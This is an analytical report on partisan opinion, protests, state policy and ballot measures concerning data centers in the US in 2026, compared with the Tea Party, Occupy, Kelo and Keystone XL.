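In Milltown's poll, only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) described unfamiliarity as part of the reason for people's unease. Developers would benefit if more information eased that concern, but in Pew's January figures, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers thought they were bad for energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. This doesn't prove that information turns people against data centers, because opponents have more reason to read about them.

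Polls differ on whether the parties moved apart. Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*, report that attitudes became more polarized in six months. Pew's figures suggest that the parties moved together. The share of Republicans who thought data centers harmed nearby residents' quality of life rose 18 points, from 24% to 42%, while the share of all adults who thought so rose 19 points. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) likewise reported that opposition jumped in both parties in the Annenberg surveys.

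However, the issue was becoming more closely tied to party. In Politico's January poll, 38% of Americans thought Republicans favored building data centers more than Democrats did. By October nearly half thought so, and 44% expected Democrats to be the party that would block local projects. Voters often adjust their opinions to match their party's, so this perception could widen the gap between Republican and Democratic voters. It could also hurt Republican candidates without changing what Republican voters think about a data center near their homes.

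### The reasons each side gives

Pew's January survey of 8,512 adults has the clearest comparison by party. The table shows the share of Republicans and Democrats, including those who lean toward each party, who thought data centers were mostly bad for each item listed.

| Mostly bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 50% | 31% | 19 points |
| Home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
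| Quality of life nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 points |
| Local jobs | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| Local tax revenue | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

In their complaints about data centers, Democratic and Republican voters both put the environment, energy costs and quality of life well ahead of jobs and taxes. Democrats put the environment first. Republicans put energy costs first, but by only two points. These figures are old, and opinion was changing fast. They also measure what people think data centers do, which isn't necessarily why they oppose one.

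In an April web survey, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, but it didn't publish the answers by party. Half of them mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five cited traffic, population growth or better uses for the land, and a similar share cited costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the rest objected to AI itself.

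**Electricity bills** may be the easiest complaint for the two parties to share. In the June Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of people feared higher bills (Allwork.Space, 2026). Only one in five of Gallup's opponents brought up costs of any kind, probably because many people will agree that bills are a worry if a pollster suggests it but wouldn't name it first. A 30-year-old Republican from Arlington, Virginia, told the Associated Press that data centers help the country compete but that he worried about how much electricity they use. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026), the AP story that quotes him, also reports that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact grew from 41% to 53% in a year, mostly because of Democrats.

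People who say data centers harm the environment may mean climate change or local water. In El Centro, California, a protester said data centers were a nonpartisan issue because of climate change. The Trump voters whom The Verge interviewed in Spring Hill worried instead about groundwater and PFAS. Either concern could lead someone to tell Pew that data centers are bad for the environment, so the 31% of Republicans who said so may include few people who would go to a climate march. Many people who don't worry about the environment also oppose data centers. In Gallup's March poll, 52% of people who didn't worry about environmental quality opposed a local data center, compared with 78% of those who did.

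How much **water** data centers use is disputed, partly because national and local figures differ so much. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, estimated that data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, well under 1% of national use, and more than ten times as much indirectly through power plants. But in The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's supply in 2021. Residents of a dry county can therefore have good reason to worry even if data centers use a small share of the nation's water.

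**Noise and farmland** are complaints about a particular place, which probably makes them easier for Republicans to share. In Pew's surveys, the share of rural residents who thought data centers were bad for the environment rose from 32% to 50% between January and the summer. Rural areas mostly vote Republican, and most new centers are planned there. The woman in Spring Hill who didn't want a "big blight" on the hills and the opponent in Frederick, Maryland, who wanted to keep farmland and green space objected to similar things, and neither argument requires a view on climate change or Trump.

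Supporters and opponents both cite **jobs**. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of supporters mentioned job opportunities. In January, Pew found that 25% of people thought data centers were good for local jobs and 15% thought they were bad, but by the summer the two groups were about equal. Opponents who cite jobs may mean that a finished center employs few people, or that the AI inside it will replace workers elsewhere. A developer can address the first complaint by hiring more local people, but not the second.

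The parties are harder to compare on complaints that are mainly about AI. Kremer talks about chatbots that harm children, and Humans First listed surveillance first among AI's dangers. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative impact on privacy and data security, and 6% expected a positive one. Expectations for children's safety online were nearly as negative. Annenberg did not break down either result by party.

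People who fear surveillance may fear different uses of it. The Trump supporter in Kenilworth generally backed ICE, so she would probably not object to software that helped it find people to deport, but the progressives who wrote to the rally's organizer probably would. Left and right also both attack technology billionaires but disagree about whether Trump is on the billionaires' side.

### Opinion on AI in general

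In a June 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, so a general fear of AI can't explain why Democrats are about 15 points more opposed to data centers than Republicans. Democrats' greater concern about the environment is a better explanation, and Trump's enthusiasm for data centers may be another.

In Annenberg's summer survey, majorities of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was larger among Democrats (80%) than Republicans (58%). MAGA supporters in CNBC's poll were fairly comfortable with AI itself. Nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would accept a data center within 10 miles, but people can support AI development without wanting to live near a data center.

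Annenberg's surveys provide further evidence that these are separate opinions. Between spring and summer, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Frequent AI users were much more hopeful about its effect on the country, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, almost the same as the 64% of people who never used AI.

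A University of Virginia experiment comparing attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills seems to suggest the opposite. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but that with data centers "they are passing judgment on the AI industry at large." If that judgment were mainly about what AI will do to the country, frequent AI users should have been less opposed in Annenberg's survey, and they weren't. But people can like a chatbot and still distrust the company that makes it, and Annenberg's questions about the effects of AI wouldn't have measured that distrust.

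## What did left and right want done, and did they still agree by the November elections?

Left and right largely agreed that developers should be open about their plans, protect local water and electricity bills, and give people nearby some say. They disagreed about whether to halt construction first, either across a state or nationwide. This disagreement never followed party lines closely, and by autumn it followed them even less, since a Republican candidate for governor was demanding a moratorium while the pro-Trump chair of Humans First had come out against moratoriums. On November 3, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but these were all local and did not resolve the question of a wider halt.

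### The demands in July

Humans First said on its protest site, "We do not support a national data center moratorium." It wanted transparency, "a fair deal" and protection of local resources. The groups that took part on July 18 made more specific demands. Reuters lists an open development process, protection of resources and environmental health, community benefits such as well-paying union jobs, and a way to hold developers accountable for broken promises.

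Most of these demands assume that somebody will build the data center, since a town can't enforce the promises of a company it has turned away. The organizers wanted something closer to a contract, in which the developer commits to a limit on water use and a number of jobs, and the town takes back a tax break if the developer misses either target. With such a contract, opponents in Kenilworth wouldn't have needed to believe the mayor's promise about water.

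Kremer and some organizers also told Reuters that they didn't support moratoriums like New York's. That goes further than the protest site, which rejects only a national moratorium and defends every American's right to protect "their community and their state." A New Yorker could fairly read those words as support for New York's recent moratorium.

### New York's executive order

New York's halt came from an executive order by the governor. On June 4 the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would have stopped state permits for a year for new data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more. Instead of signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, issued Executive Order No. 62 on July 14, four days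 before the protests. The order pauses environmental permits for up to a year, but only for projects above 50 megawatts. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) compares the two measures.

Hochul's staff said an order was faster and the bill needed more negotiation, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). The bill's sponsor, state senator Kristen Gonzalez, supported the order. But the higher threshold left some projects unaffected. In Orangetown, DataBank wanted to add 15 megawatts to its site, and its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the expanded site would stay under 50 megawatts. The local planning board slowed the project instead, by requiring a deeper environmental review.

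New York is also a fairly small data center market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 megawatts of data centers running at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. But the state had four hyperscale centers and applications pending for 39 more.

Groups on the left mostly thought Hochul had done too little. Public Citizen welcomed the pause but said she should not have bypassed the bill, which would have required data centers to run on 90% renewable energy by 2040. The environmental group Food & Water Watch had asked for "a complete pause on new construction" in *Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI/Crypto Data Center Moratorium* (2026). After the order, its policy director told Inside Climate News he hoped New York would extend the pause to nearly the three years the group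 had originally proposed.

The same demand was common elsewhere on the left. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause in construction. WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center* reported that Bayly Winder, a Democratic candidate for Congress, called for a national moratorium and organized a rally of about 100 people in southern New Jersey. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) describes how climate activists and the local Democratic Socialists of America held public discussions in Seattle, which later became the largest US city with a moratorium.

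The July list's demand for union jobs, which might seem to come from the left, conflicts with a moratorium. Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, told Inside Climate News that New York's halt "kills good-paying union jobs." Members of the building trades often come to packed council meetings to answer complaints about a project, which companies' own executives rarely do, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*, an Associated Press article (Levy, 2026).

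### Should a town or a state decide?

The best argument for a statewide rule is that when one town refuses a data center, it may only move to another. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund made roughly this point to Inside Climate News about rules that vary by municipality. A statewide rule could also protect the Kenilworth opponents who live in neighboring Union, who would have no vote if each town decided for itself.

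But a statewide halt also stops towns that want a data center, and some towns benefit from them. In Quincy, Washington, data centers account for more than half of the local property-tax base, an example the investor Gavin Baker used to defend them. Hochul had earlier said municipalities should decide the issue. Humans First believes each community should decide, which gives it a principled reason to accept a town's ban and oppose a state's. It probably had a political reason too, since Sanders and other people its supporters dislike backed a national moratorium.

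Left and right could still have agreed, without settling this, to ban secret deals, require early notice, limit noise and water use, and make companies pay for the power lines they need. They would have had more trouble agreeing on where the electricity should come from. The renewable energy requirement in New York's bill was a climate policy, and Humans First had left climate change out of its case.

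### The county where a moratorium wasn't enough

In Hernando County, Florida, some of the conservatives who answered Humans First's call wanted much more than the group did. The county commission had already voted 4–0 on June 23 for a one-year moratorium on large data centers (Safuto, 2026, *Hernando commission approves 365-day data center moratorium*), but the organizers of the July 18 rally in Spring Hill wanted a ban. "We are going to fight, fight, fight," a 71-year-old woman at their table told The Verge (*The right-wing boomers protesting data centers have a lot in common*).

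Residents had been asking for a ban since at least early June. One of them, Amy Evans, told the commissioners that a one-year moratorium "is only going to give them the right," presumably meaning that developers could build once it ended. The county attorney, Jon Jouben, advised that a ban would be a "taking" under the Bert Harris Act, a Florida law that lets owners claim compensation when government rules burden their land too heavily, but that a moratorium of a year or less would not. Tampa Bay Beacons (2026) reports that several residents at the early June meeting said the county should put their well-being ahead of landowners' rights even if somebody sued. Their position is nearly the opposite of what conservatives usually say about land, although Hernando votes heavily Republican.

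The Sierra Club asked for less. Its representative, DeeVon Quirolo, called the moratorium "a smart move" as a first step and suggested that the county allow small data centers that recycle their water and run on solar power. She also told the commission that a bill Governor DeSantis had recently signed lets counties ban the largest centers, which seems to conflict with Jouben's advice. They could both be right if the new law permits a ban but owners can still demand compensation for it.

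So in Hernando the environmental group was the moderate one. The county was also one of the clearer cases of shared action before July 18, because Quirolo and residents who wanted a full ban spoke at the same meeting in support of the same vote. One commissioner worried about low-frequency noise, and other speakers brought up Chinese computer chips and government surveillance.

In May, Hill County, a rural county south of Fort Worth, voted 3 to 2 for a one-year pause on data centers, apparently the first by any Texas county (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Within three weeks, a developer had sued the county and three commissioners for $100 million. Texas gives its counties little power over land use, and nearly half of the state's planned data centers are outside city limits, according to a later Texas Tribune article. A conservative county that wants local control may therefore have to ask the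 state for that power.

### Governors change their positions

Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had been one of the industry's strongest supporters. In November 2025 he celebrated a $40 billion investment by Google and called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" (Fortune, 2026). By August his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, was attacking him for that support. He then announced a pause on permits for new data centers until regulators had audited their effects on the grid, the water supply and local communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* describes the pause more narrowly, as applying to new grid approvals. Abbott also promised to try to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which costs more than $1 billion a year.

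In Pennsylvania, both candidates for governor started the year as supporters of data centers. By late August the Republican, Stacy Garrity, was calling for a moratorium. The Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had posed in front of earth movers in 2025 to promote AI projects, but he was now holding back permits and tax exemptions and denouncing "predatory developers." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fighting AI and Flock, today's Luddites are the revolutionaries we need*, an opinion column that supports the opposition to data centers, argues that both politicians were following the voters. Garrity's demand went further, but she risked nothing by making it, whereas Shapiro had to put his rules into effect.

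The candidates in Ohio took more expected positions. The Democrat, Amy Acton, proposed a "conditional moratorium," and the Republican, Vivek Ramaswamy, wanted data center companies to pay nearby residents' power bills, according to OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). In Wisconsin, the two candidates for governor accused each other of loving data centers.

Some of these conversions may not last. Cooper (2026), in *Big Tech Crashes Headlong Into American Democracy*, pointed out that in 2025 almost every House Republican voted for a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and towns from regulating AI, including data centers, for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A politician who voted for that version of the bill and was attacking data centers about a year later could presumably change back after an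 election.

None of this shows that the July 18 protests changed anybody's position. The same anger probably produced both the rallies and the new policies. New York, Hernando County and Hill County had all acted before the protests, and *The right rises against data centers* (Plautz, 2026) reported three days before them that grassroots opposition was already pushing Republican officials to call for more limits. Abbott announced his pause about two weeks after the protests, so they may have influenced him, but most of the rallies were small, and he also faced a challenger who was using the issue and polls that were moving against data centers everywhere.

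### Trump and the industry answer differently

Trump didn't join the retreat. He told Punchbowl News that Abbott's shift was "a mistake," and Abbott's office answered that "Texans must come first." On August 31 Trump wrote on his social network that a community would reject data centers only if it wanted to end up "backwards and poor," and that towns that wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign." Axios' *Let data reign* reported "rare frustration and confusion" among his followers and said Republicans in close races had spent weeks trying to get away from the issue.

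The industry was more conciliatory. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, had about $50 million and began a campaign of advertising, research and local organizing in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It argued that data centers should benefit communities first and that companies should pay for what they consume. It cited Texas, among other states, as a model and praised Abbott's new approach as the right balance. The president and the industry campaign therefore disagreed about whether Abbott had made a mistake.

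Baker made similar concessions in his case for data centers, which the head of Nvidia and other technology leaders shared. He thought new projects should have to use closed-loop cooling, and that special electricity rates for very large customers could make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need.

Humans First's demands in July were closer to Build American AI's position than to Food & Water Watch's. Humans First and Build American AI both accepted that construction would continue if companies paid their way, and both said communities should have a choice. They differed mainly over whether the companies could be trusted to honor these terms. A town that learned about a project when it heard the bulldozers is unlikely to be persuaded by an advertisement promising it a choice, and the industry had made most of these concessions only after it started losing.

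### The bus tour and the Florida primary

Kremer kept up the pressure on her own party. Transformer reported that she was meeting lawmakers in Washington four days after the protests and that the group planned to train more local organizers. On August 20, *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (Parks, 2026) reported that Humans First would tour the country by bus to argue that residents were subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a say. Talcott wrote in September that the tour's route through important midterm states would make things harder for Republican candidates, who already had to choose between Trump's position and their voters'.

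The tour went ahead and stopped in Lincoln, a small city in central Illinois, in late September (Raju, 2026, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*). So Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee, was touring in opposition to the president's policy less than six weeks before an election. This doesn't show whether she changed any votes.

In Florida's Republican primary for governor in August, James Fishback went much further, running partly on a promise to ban data centers outright. He got about 10% of the vote, and Byron Donalds won in a landslide, according to WSLR, a community radio station in Sarasota.

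The result suggests that proposing a ban wasn't enough to rescue a weak candidate. It doesn't show that Republicans stop caring about data centers when they vote. Donalds had run advertisements promising to "protect Florida families and communities from data centers," so a Republican who disliked data centers could vote for either man. Donalds also had Trump's endorsement and was far better known.

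### The vote on November 3

Voters decided 41 local measures on data centers in 10 states on November 3. About a third of the measures would have helped data centers, and voters rejected those, although Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC as describing all 41 as restrictions on construction. Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the full breakdown.

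| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large centers only | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter-approval requirement or a financial guarantee | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a rezoning or another step toward construction | 6 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
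| Rejected a review requirement for new developments | 1 |

The last row, Harwood, North Dakota, is the industry's only win. The proposed review there also covered other industrial developments, so some voters may have rejected it for reasons unrelated to data centers.

Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Ohio had 21 of them, including four in the town of Wilmington, each of which would have rezoned a different piece of land. The measures are also not a representative sample of the country. More than half started as citizen initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Even so, it is remarkable that the industry lost 40 of the 41. It lost every measure in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, the three states where Build American AI had started its campaign,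 although the campaign was aimed partly at the 2027 legislative sessions.

A few of the measures resembled what organizers had asked for in July. Perry, Ohio, will require hyperscale developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, Ohio, will hold a vote on any project that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. But 20 of the 27 measures voters approved were bans or moratoriums, which is closer to what the protesters in Spring Hill wanted.

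Kremer could be happy with those results too, because a town that bans data centers is deciding for itself. So could Food & Water Watch and, for their own reasons, Black environmental organizers. Mahoney traces much of the current fight to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility of Elon Musk's xAI, and describes their demand as a meaningful say in whether such places get built. Humans First had called such a say "liberty," while the left called it environmental justice. A local ballot measure gave both sides what they asked for, but it did not make them agree on whether a state should be able to do the same.

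### Did Republicans vote for the limits?

Nobody seems to have published the results by party, but the overall vote suggests how many Republicans opposed data centers. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters rejected data center development. If that figure covers everyone who voted on the measures, half of them were Democrats and half Republicans, and every Democrat voted against data centers, then 54% of Republicans must have done so too to supply the other 27 points. If Democrats were 60% of the voters instead, the Republican minimum falls to about 43%. Democrats were surely not unanimous, so the share of Republicans who voted against data centers was probably higher in either case.

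A poll in Ohio supports this. In October, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers, according to a Bowling Green State University survey cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Trump won the state by 11 points, so support could hardly have reached 71% without many of his voters.

Voters could support a ban without abandoning their party over it. An Ohio Republican could vote to keep data centers out of town and, on the same ballot, vote for Senator Jon Husted, whose Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers." Brown won. In August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had written to AI companies that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" (Waldman quotes the memo). But the committee was asking the companies to improve the industry's image in Ohio, so it had reason to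 exaggerate the problem.

Brown may well have won some Republicans this way, but Democrats did well almost everywhere that day. They gained a net 262 state legislative seats, and as of two days later Republicans hadn't increased their numbers in any chamber. A better test would be whether Brown gained more ground in precincts near a proposed data center than in similar precincts without one. Researchers could also check whether towns that passed a ban by a wide margin moved toward him more than their neighbors did.

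## How do the protests compare with the Tea Party and earlier left-right alliances?

The July 18 protests began much as the Tea Party's first national rallies did, but they were far smaller, and Humans First used "liberty" in nearly the opposite sense from the Tea Party. The protests shared a target with Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest against banks and inequality, but used different methods. The closest precedents are the alliances between conservatives and environmentalists against the Keystone XL oil pipeline and against an electric utility in Georgia, which each side joined for its own reasons.

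Kremer, who had helped lead the Tea Party, told Axios that the protests were "in the spirit of the Tea Party." She also predicted, according to The New Republic, that they would power a revolution on the same scale. The magazine's writer added Occupy to the comparison after watching the rally in Kenilworth.

### April 15, 2009

The Tea Party started with about 20 coordinated protests in February 2009, after Rick Santelli, an editor at the business channel CNBC, attacked a federal plan to refinance mortgages and called for a "Chicago Tea Party." National conservative groups, including Americans for Prosperity and FreedomWorks, then set up a website where anyone could plan a rally for April 15, the federal income tax filing deadline. Rafail and McCarthy (2023), in *The Tea Party*, counted at least 1,022 rallies that day.

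*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) estimates that between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009. It combines the movement's own reports with counts from The New York Times and a Kansas City think tank. The low figure averages the three sources, and the high one uses the largest number for each county. By the low figure, the 542 counties with a reported rally averaged 815 protesters each. The data center protests of July 18, 2026, had about a seventh as many rallies and probably less than 1% as many people.

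That comparison is a little unfair to Humans First, because the Tea Party's April rallies were its second attempt. The Tea Party's February protests were also small, and Humans First's 142 sites were about seven times as many. But the Tea Party grew from 20 protests to a thousand in under two months, and nothing similar happened after July 18.

Public opinion can't explain the difference. About 60% of American adults opposed a local data center in the summer of 2026, while Rafail and McCarthy estimate that roughly 30% supported the Tea Party. They attribute the Tea Party's timing to a recession that threatened people's finances and to Barack Obama's election, which made many white conservative Christians fear for their place in society. Both events affected the whole country at once. A data center mainly threatens the people near it, and most opponents don't know of one near their homes,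 so they have less reason to spend a Saturday protesting.

### What the Tea Party meant by liberty

The Tea Party set out its principles in the *Contract from America*, a list of ten demands for candidates in the 2010 elections, which The Patriot Post has reprinted. The Contract treats liberty as freedom from government interference. It describes liberties as "inherent, not granted by our government" and says people must be free from "excessive control over our economic choices." It argues that when government increases its power over the marketplace, "our liberties are diminished."

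By that standard, a council that refuses to rezone land for a data center infringes on liberty. The Contract also calls for fewer regulatory barriers to energy production, which data center companies want too. Kremer's May letter to Trump called for government approval of powerful AI systems before release, a position that is hard to reconcile with the Contract.

The Tea Party and the data center protests do share some common ground. The Contract calls for returning some federal programs to "the states or local authorities," and its complaints are about Washington rather than town councils. A Tea Party supporter could also have objected to New Jersey's $250 million tax credit for CoreWeave as another bailout. And the Tea Party was never against government in general. Skocpol and Williamson, in *Making Sense of the Tea Party*, found that its supporters opposed taxes and regulations on business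 but favored "draconian" steps against illegal immigration.

Skocpol and Williamson also describe Tea Party supporters as determined to "take their country back" from Democrats. Humans First used almost the same words in 2026, but it wanted the country back from "Big AI." Unlike in 2009, a Democrat could accept the slogan.

### Which came first, the national group or the local ones?

Opponents of the Tea Party called it astroturf almost immediately, and Rafail and McCarthy think they were partly right. Wealthy conservative groups wrote the message and provided the website. They had tried to start similar movements several times before, with little success. This time local activists took over, and by the end of 2009 there were 743 local chapters. The national groups gave the chapters almost nothing beyond use of the websites.

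In 2026 local opposition came first, so the accusation of astroturfing fits the July 18 protests less well than it fits the first Tea Party rallies.

The Tea Party's decline is discouraging for anyone who hopes to copy it. Rafail and McCarthy identified more than 3,500 local groups that were active at some point, but fewer than 300 showed any activity in 2014, and Tax Day events had fallen to 22. They blame the lack of ties between chapters, a fear of government repression, and changing economic and political conditions. Many activists had also decided that protests didn't work and turned to meetings and book clubs. Humans First's plan to train local organizers might prevent a similar lack of ties between local groups. But local data center groups also face a problem the Tea Party didn't, because their fight may end when the developer withdraws or finishes the building.

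### The rainfall study

Kremer's comparison assumes that the Tea Party's rallies changed politics, which is difficult to prove because places with big rallies may have been turning conservative anyway. Madestam and colleagues dealt with this problem by using rain. Rain on the day of a rally lowers attendance but has nothing to do with how a county votes, so it made some rallies smaller roughly at random.

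The study classed a county as rainy if it got at least a tenth of an inch of rain on April 15, 2009, the day of the rallies, and 588 of its 2,758 counties did. Because some places are wetter than others, it compared counties with similar historical chances of rain. It also adjusted for population, income, race, unemployment and earlier election results. As a check, it tested whether rain that day was related to the 2008 vote, which the rain couldn't have affected, and found no significant relationship.

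On average, 0.161% of a county's population protested. Rain reduced that share by 0.082 percentage points, or about half. In the November 2010 House elections, the share of the population that voted Republican was 1.04 points higher in dry counties than in rainy ones. If the rallies' size explains the whole difference, each additional protester brought in 1.04 ÷ 0.082 Republican votes, or nearly 13. The paper's estimate is 12.6. The number of Democratic votes barely changed.

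The rallies seem to have affected more than voting. Dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organizers the next year, and members of Congress from dry districts cast roughly one more conservative vote in 2010 out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union scored. In an October 2010 survey of about 1,100 people, those in dry districts were 6.5 percentage points more likely to believe that Americans had less freedom than in 2008. These results are better evidence than anything from 2026 that a rally can spread a complaint about liberty to people who may not have attended.

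The estimate of nearly 13 votes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21, is much less certain than the finding that dry weather helped Republicans. Rain also reduced newspaper coverage of the Tea Party that week by 20–25% and may have made the rallies less inspiring for those who came, so attendance alone may not account for the votes. The estimate describes the protesters whom rain would have kept at home. The study suggests that they could be more moderate than committed activists and have more influence on their neighbors.

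Another difficulty is that rain falls on whole regions at once, so the 588 rainy counties amount to far fewer than 588 independent tests. The study allowed for this by treating counties in the same state as related, and it repeated the analysis with rain from other days between 1980 and 2008. None of those days produced a combined effect as large.

Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies added 3.2 to 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide. They say they multiplied turnout by the votes per protester, but multiplying their turnout figures by 12.6 votes per protester gives 5.5 to 10 million. The published total works out to about seven votes per protester, so it is best treated as a rough guess. They partly acknowledge this by calling it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation."

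The study gives Humans First little reason to expect a similar effect. At 12.6 votes per protester, 3,000 protesters would have moved about 38,000 votes, spread over 42 states. It's also unclear who would have received those votes. The Tea Party's supporters could vote Republican, but the July 18 protesters included Democrats, Republicans and people who belonged to neither party, and by autumn candidates of both parties were promising limits on data centers. Repeating the study for 2026 probably wouldn't work, because rain can keep only a few people away from a rally of a dozen.

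### Occupy Wall Street

Occupy began on September 17, 2011, when about 2,000 protesters gathered in lower Manhattan and took over Zuccotti Park. By mid-October, demonstrations were underway or planned in 951 cities in 82 countries, according to *Changing the Subject* (Milkman, Luce and Lewis, 2014). The police cleared the park on November 15.

Occupy's slogan, "We Are the 99%," set nearly everyone against a small, rich elite. The New Republic suggests "We are the 99.999 percent" for the data center protests, since their enemy is the billionaires. The comparison fits well with what protesters in Kenilworth said about corporate tax breaks and compliant politicians. Milkman and colleagues found that most Occupy supporters were also deeply skeptical of mainstream politics, and that some were protesting for the first time. The occupiers also appealed to liberty. They called the park Liberty Square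 and compared it to the Liberty Tree of the American Revolution, much as the Tea Party took its name from the Boston protest of 1773.

But Occupy deliberately made no formal demands, which helped it attract people with many different concerns. The July protesters had specific demands, such as an end to construction on Galloping Hill Road or a ban in Hernando County, and The New Republic itself remarked on how focused they were. Occupy also rejected hierarchy and made decisions in open assemblies, while Humans First had a chair, a spokesman and paid advisers.

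The participants were different too. Highly educated young adults were overrepresented in Occupy, and its organizers included veterans of the protests against corporate globalization. Milkman and colleagues based these findings partly on a survey of 729 people at a march in May 2012, which used a method designed to produce a representative sample of a crowd. Nobody conducted a similar survey at the July 18 protests.

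The Tea Party and Occupy were both angry about the bank bailouts but drew opposite conclusions. The Tea Party's Contract from America calls the free market the only economic system that "preserves and enhances individual liberty," while Occupy blamed Wall Street for inequality. People who distrust government can object to a data center's tax credit, and people who distrust corporations can object to the company that receives it, so both can oppose the same project without resolving their disagreement from 2011.

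### Homes in New London

Left and right were united mostly in their opinion of *Kelo v. City of New London*, the 2005 case in which the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take homes for private development. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, represented Susette Kelo and her neighbors. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief supporting the homeowners. Conservatives objected to the violation of property rights. Civil rights groups added that cities had often used such powers to clear poor and Black neighborhoods, a history that Justice Clarence Thomas also raised in his dissent.

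Left and right could both appeal to property rights because people's homes were at stake. The homeowners lost in court. Most states then changed their laws, but many of the changes were weak. The law professor Ilya Somin, a critic of the decision, has argued that a number of states still let cities take property by declaring an area blighted, and define blight so broadly that almost any neighborhood could qualify.

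No left-right organization came out of the case, but the opinion lasted, and it helps explain why people in both parties still get angry when a power line is forced on landowners.

### Ranchers, tribes and a pipeline

Keystone XL would have carried crude oil from Alberta to Nebraska, where it would have joined pipelines to the Gulf Coast. Ranchers along the route, many of them Republicans, objected that a Canadian company, TransCanada, could use eminent domain to cross their land. They also worried about leaks into the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies much of the region's water. Native American tribes cited treaty rights and sacred sites, and environmental groups mainly wanted to keep the oil in the ground because of climate change.

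These groups shared an opinion and also acted together. Ranchers and tribal members formed the Cowboy and Indian Alliance, and in April 2014 they camped together on the National Mall in Washington. Both could appeal to land and water, but only partly to property, since the tribes had lost much of the same land to settlers and were defending their own sovereignty as well as the ranchers' titles.

President Obama rejected the pipeline in 2015, Trump revived it in 2017, and President Biden revoked its permit on his first day in office in 2021. The company abandoned the project that June. A southern section, from Oklahoma to the Texas coast, had already opened despite landowners' objections. The alliance delayed the rest long enough for a president to cancel it, but it never won over the national Republican Party. Conservative opponents of data centers had similarly not won over Trump in 2026.

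Some of the relationships outlived Keystone. Bold Nebraska, which had brought many of the ranchers and environmentalists together, later worked with landowners against carbon dioxide pipelines in the Midwest. Eminent domain was again the complaint conservatives and environmentalists could share.

### The Green Tea Coalition

The closest match to a formal alliance between Humans First and the Sierra Club is Georgia's Green Tea Coalition. In 2013 Debbie Dooley, a founder of the Atlanta Tea Party, joined the Sierra Club's state chapter and others in the coalition. They wanted Georgia Power, the state's dominant electric utility, to use more solar energy.

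Dooley talked about consumer choice and competition, and described the utility as a government-backed monopoly. The Sierra Club wanted cleaner power. So the conservatives in the alliance appealed to liberty, in the Tea Party's usual sense of economic freedom, and the environmentalists didn't have to. Americans for Prosperity, which had helped launch the Tea Party, opposed Dooley on solar, so the alliance divided conservatives even as it united some of them with the left.

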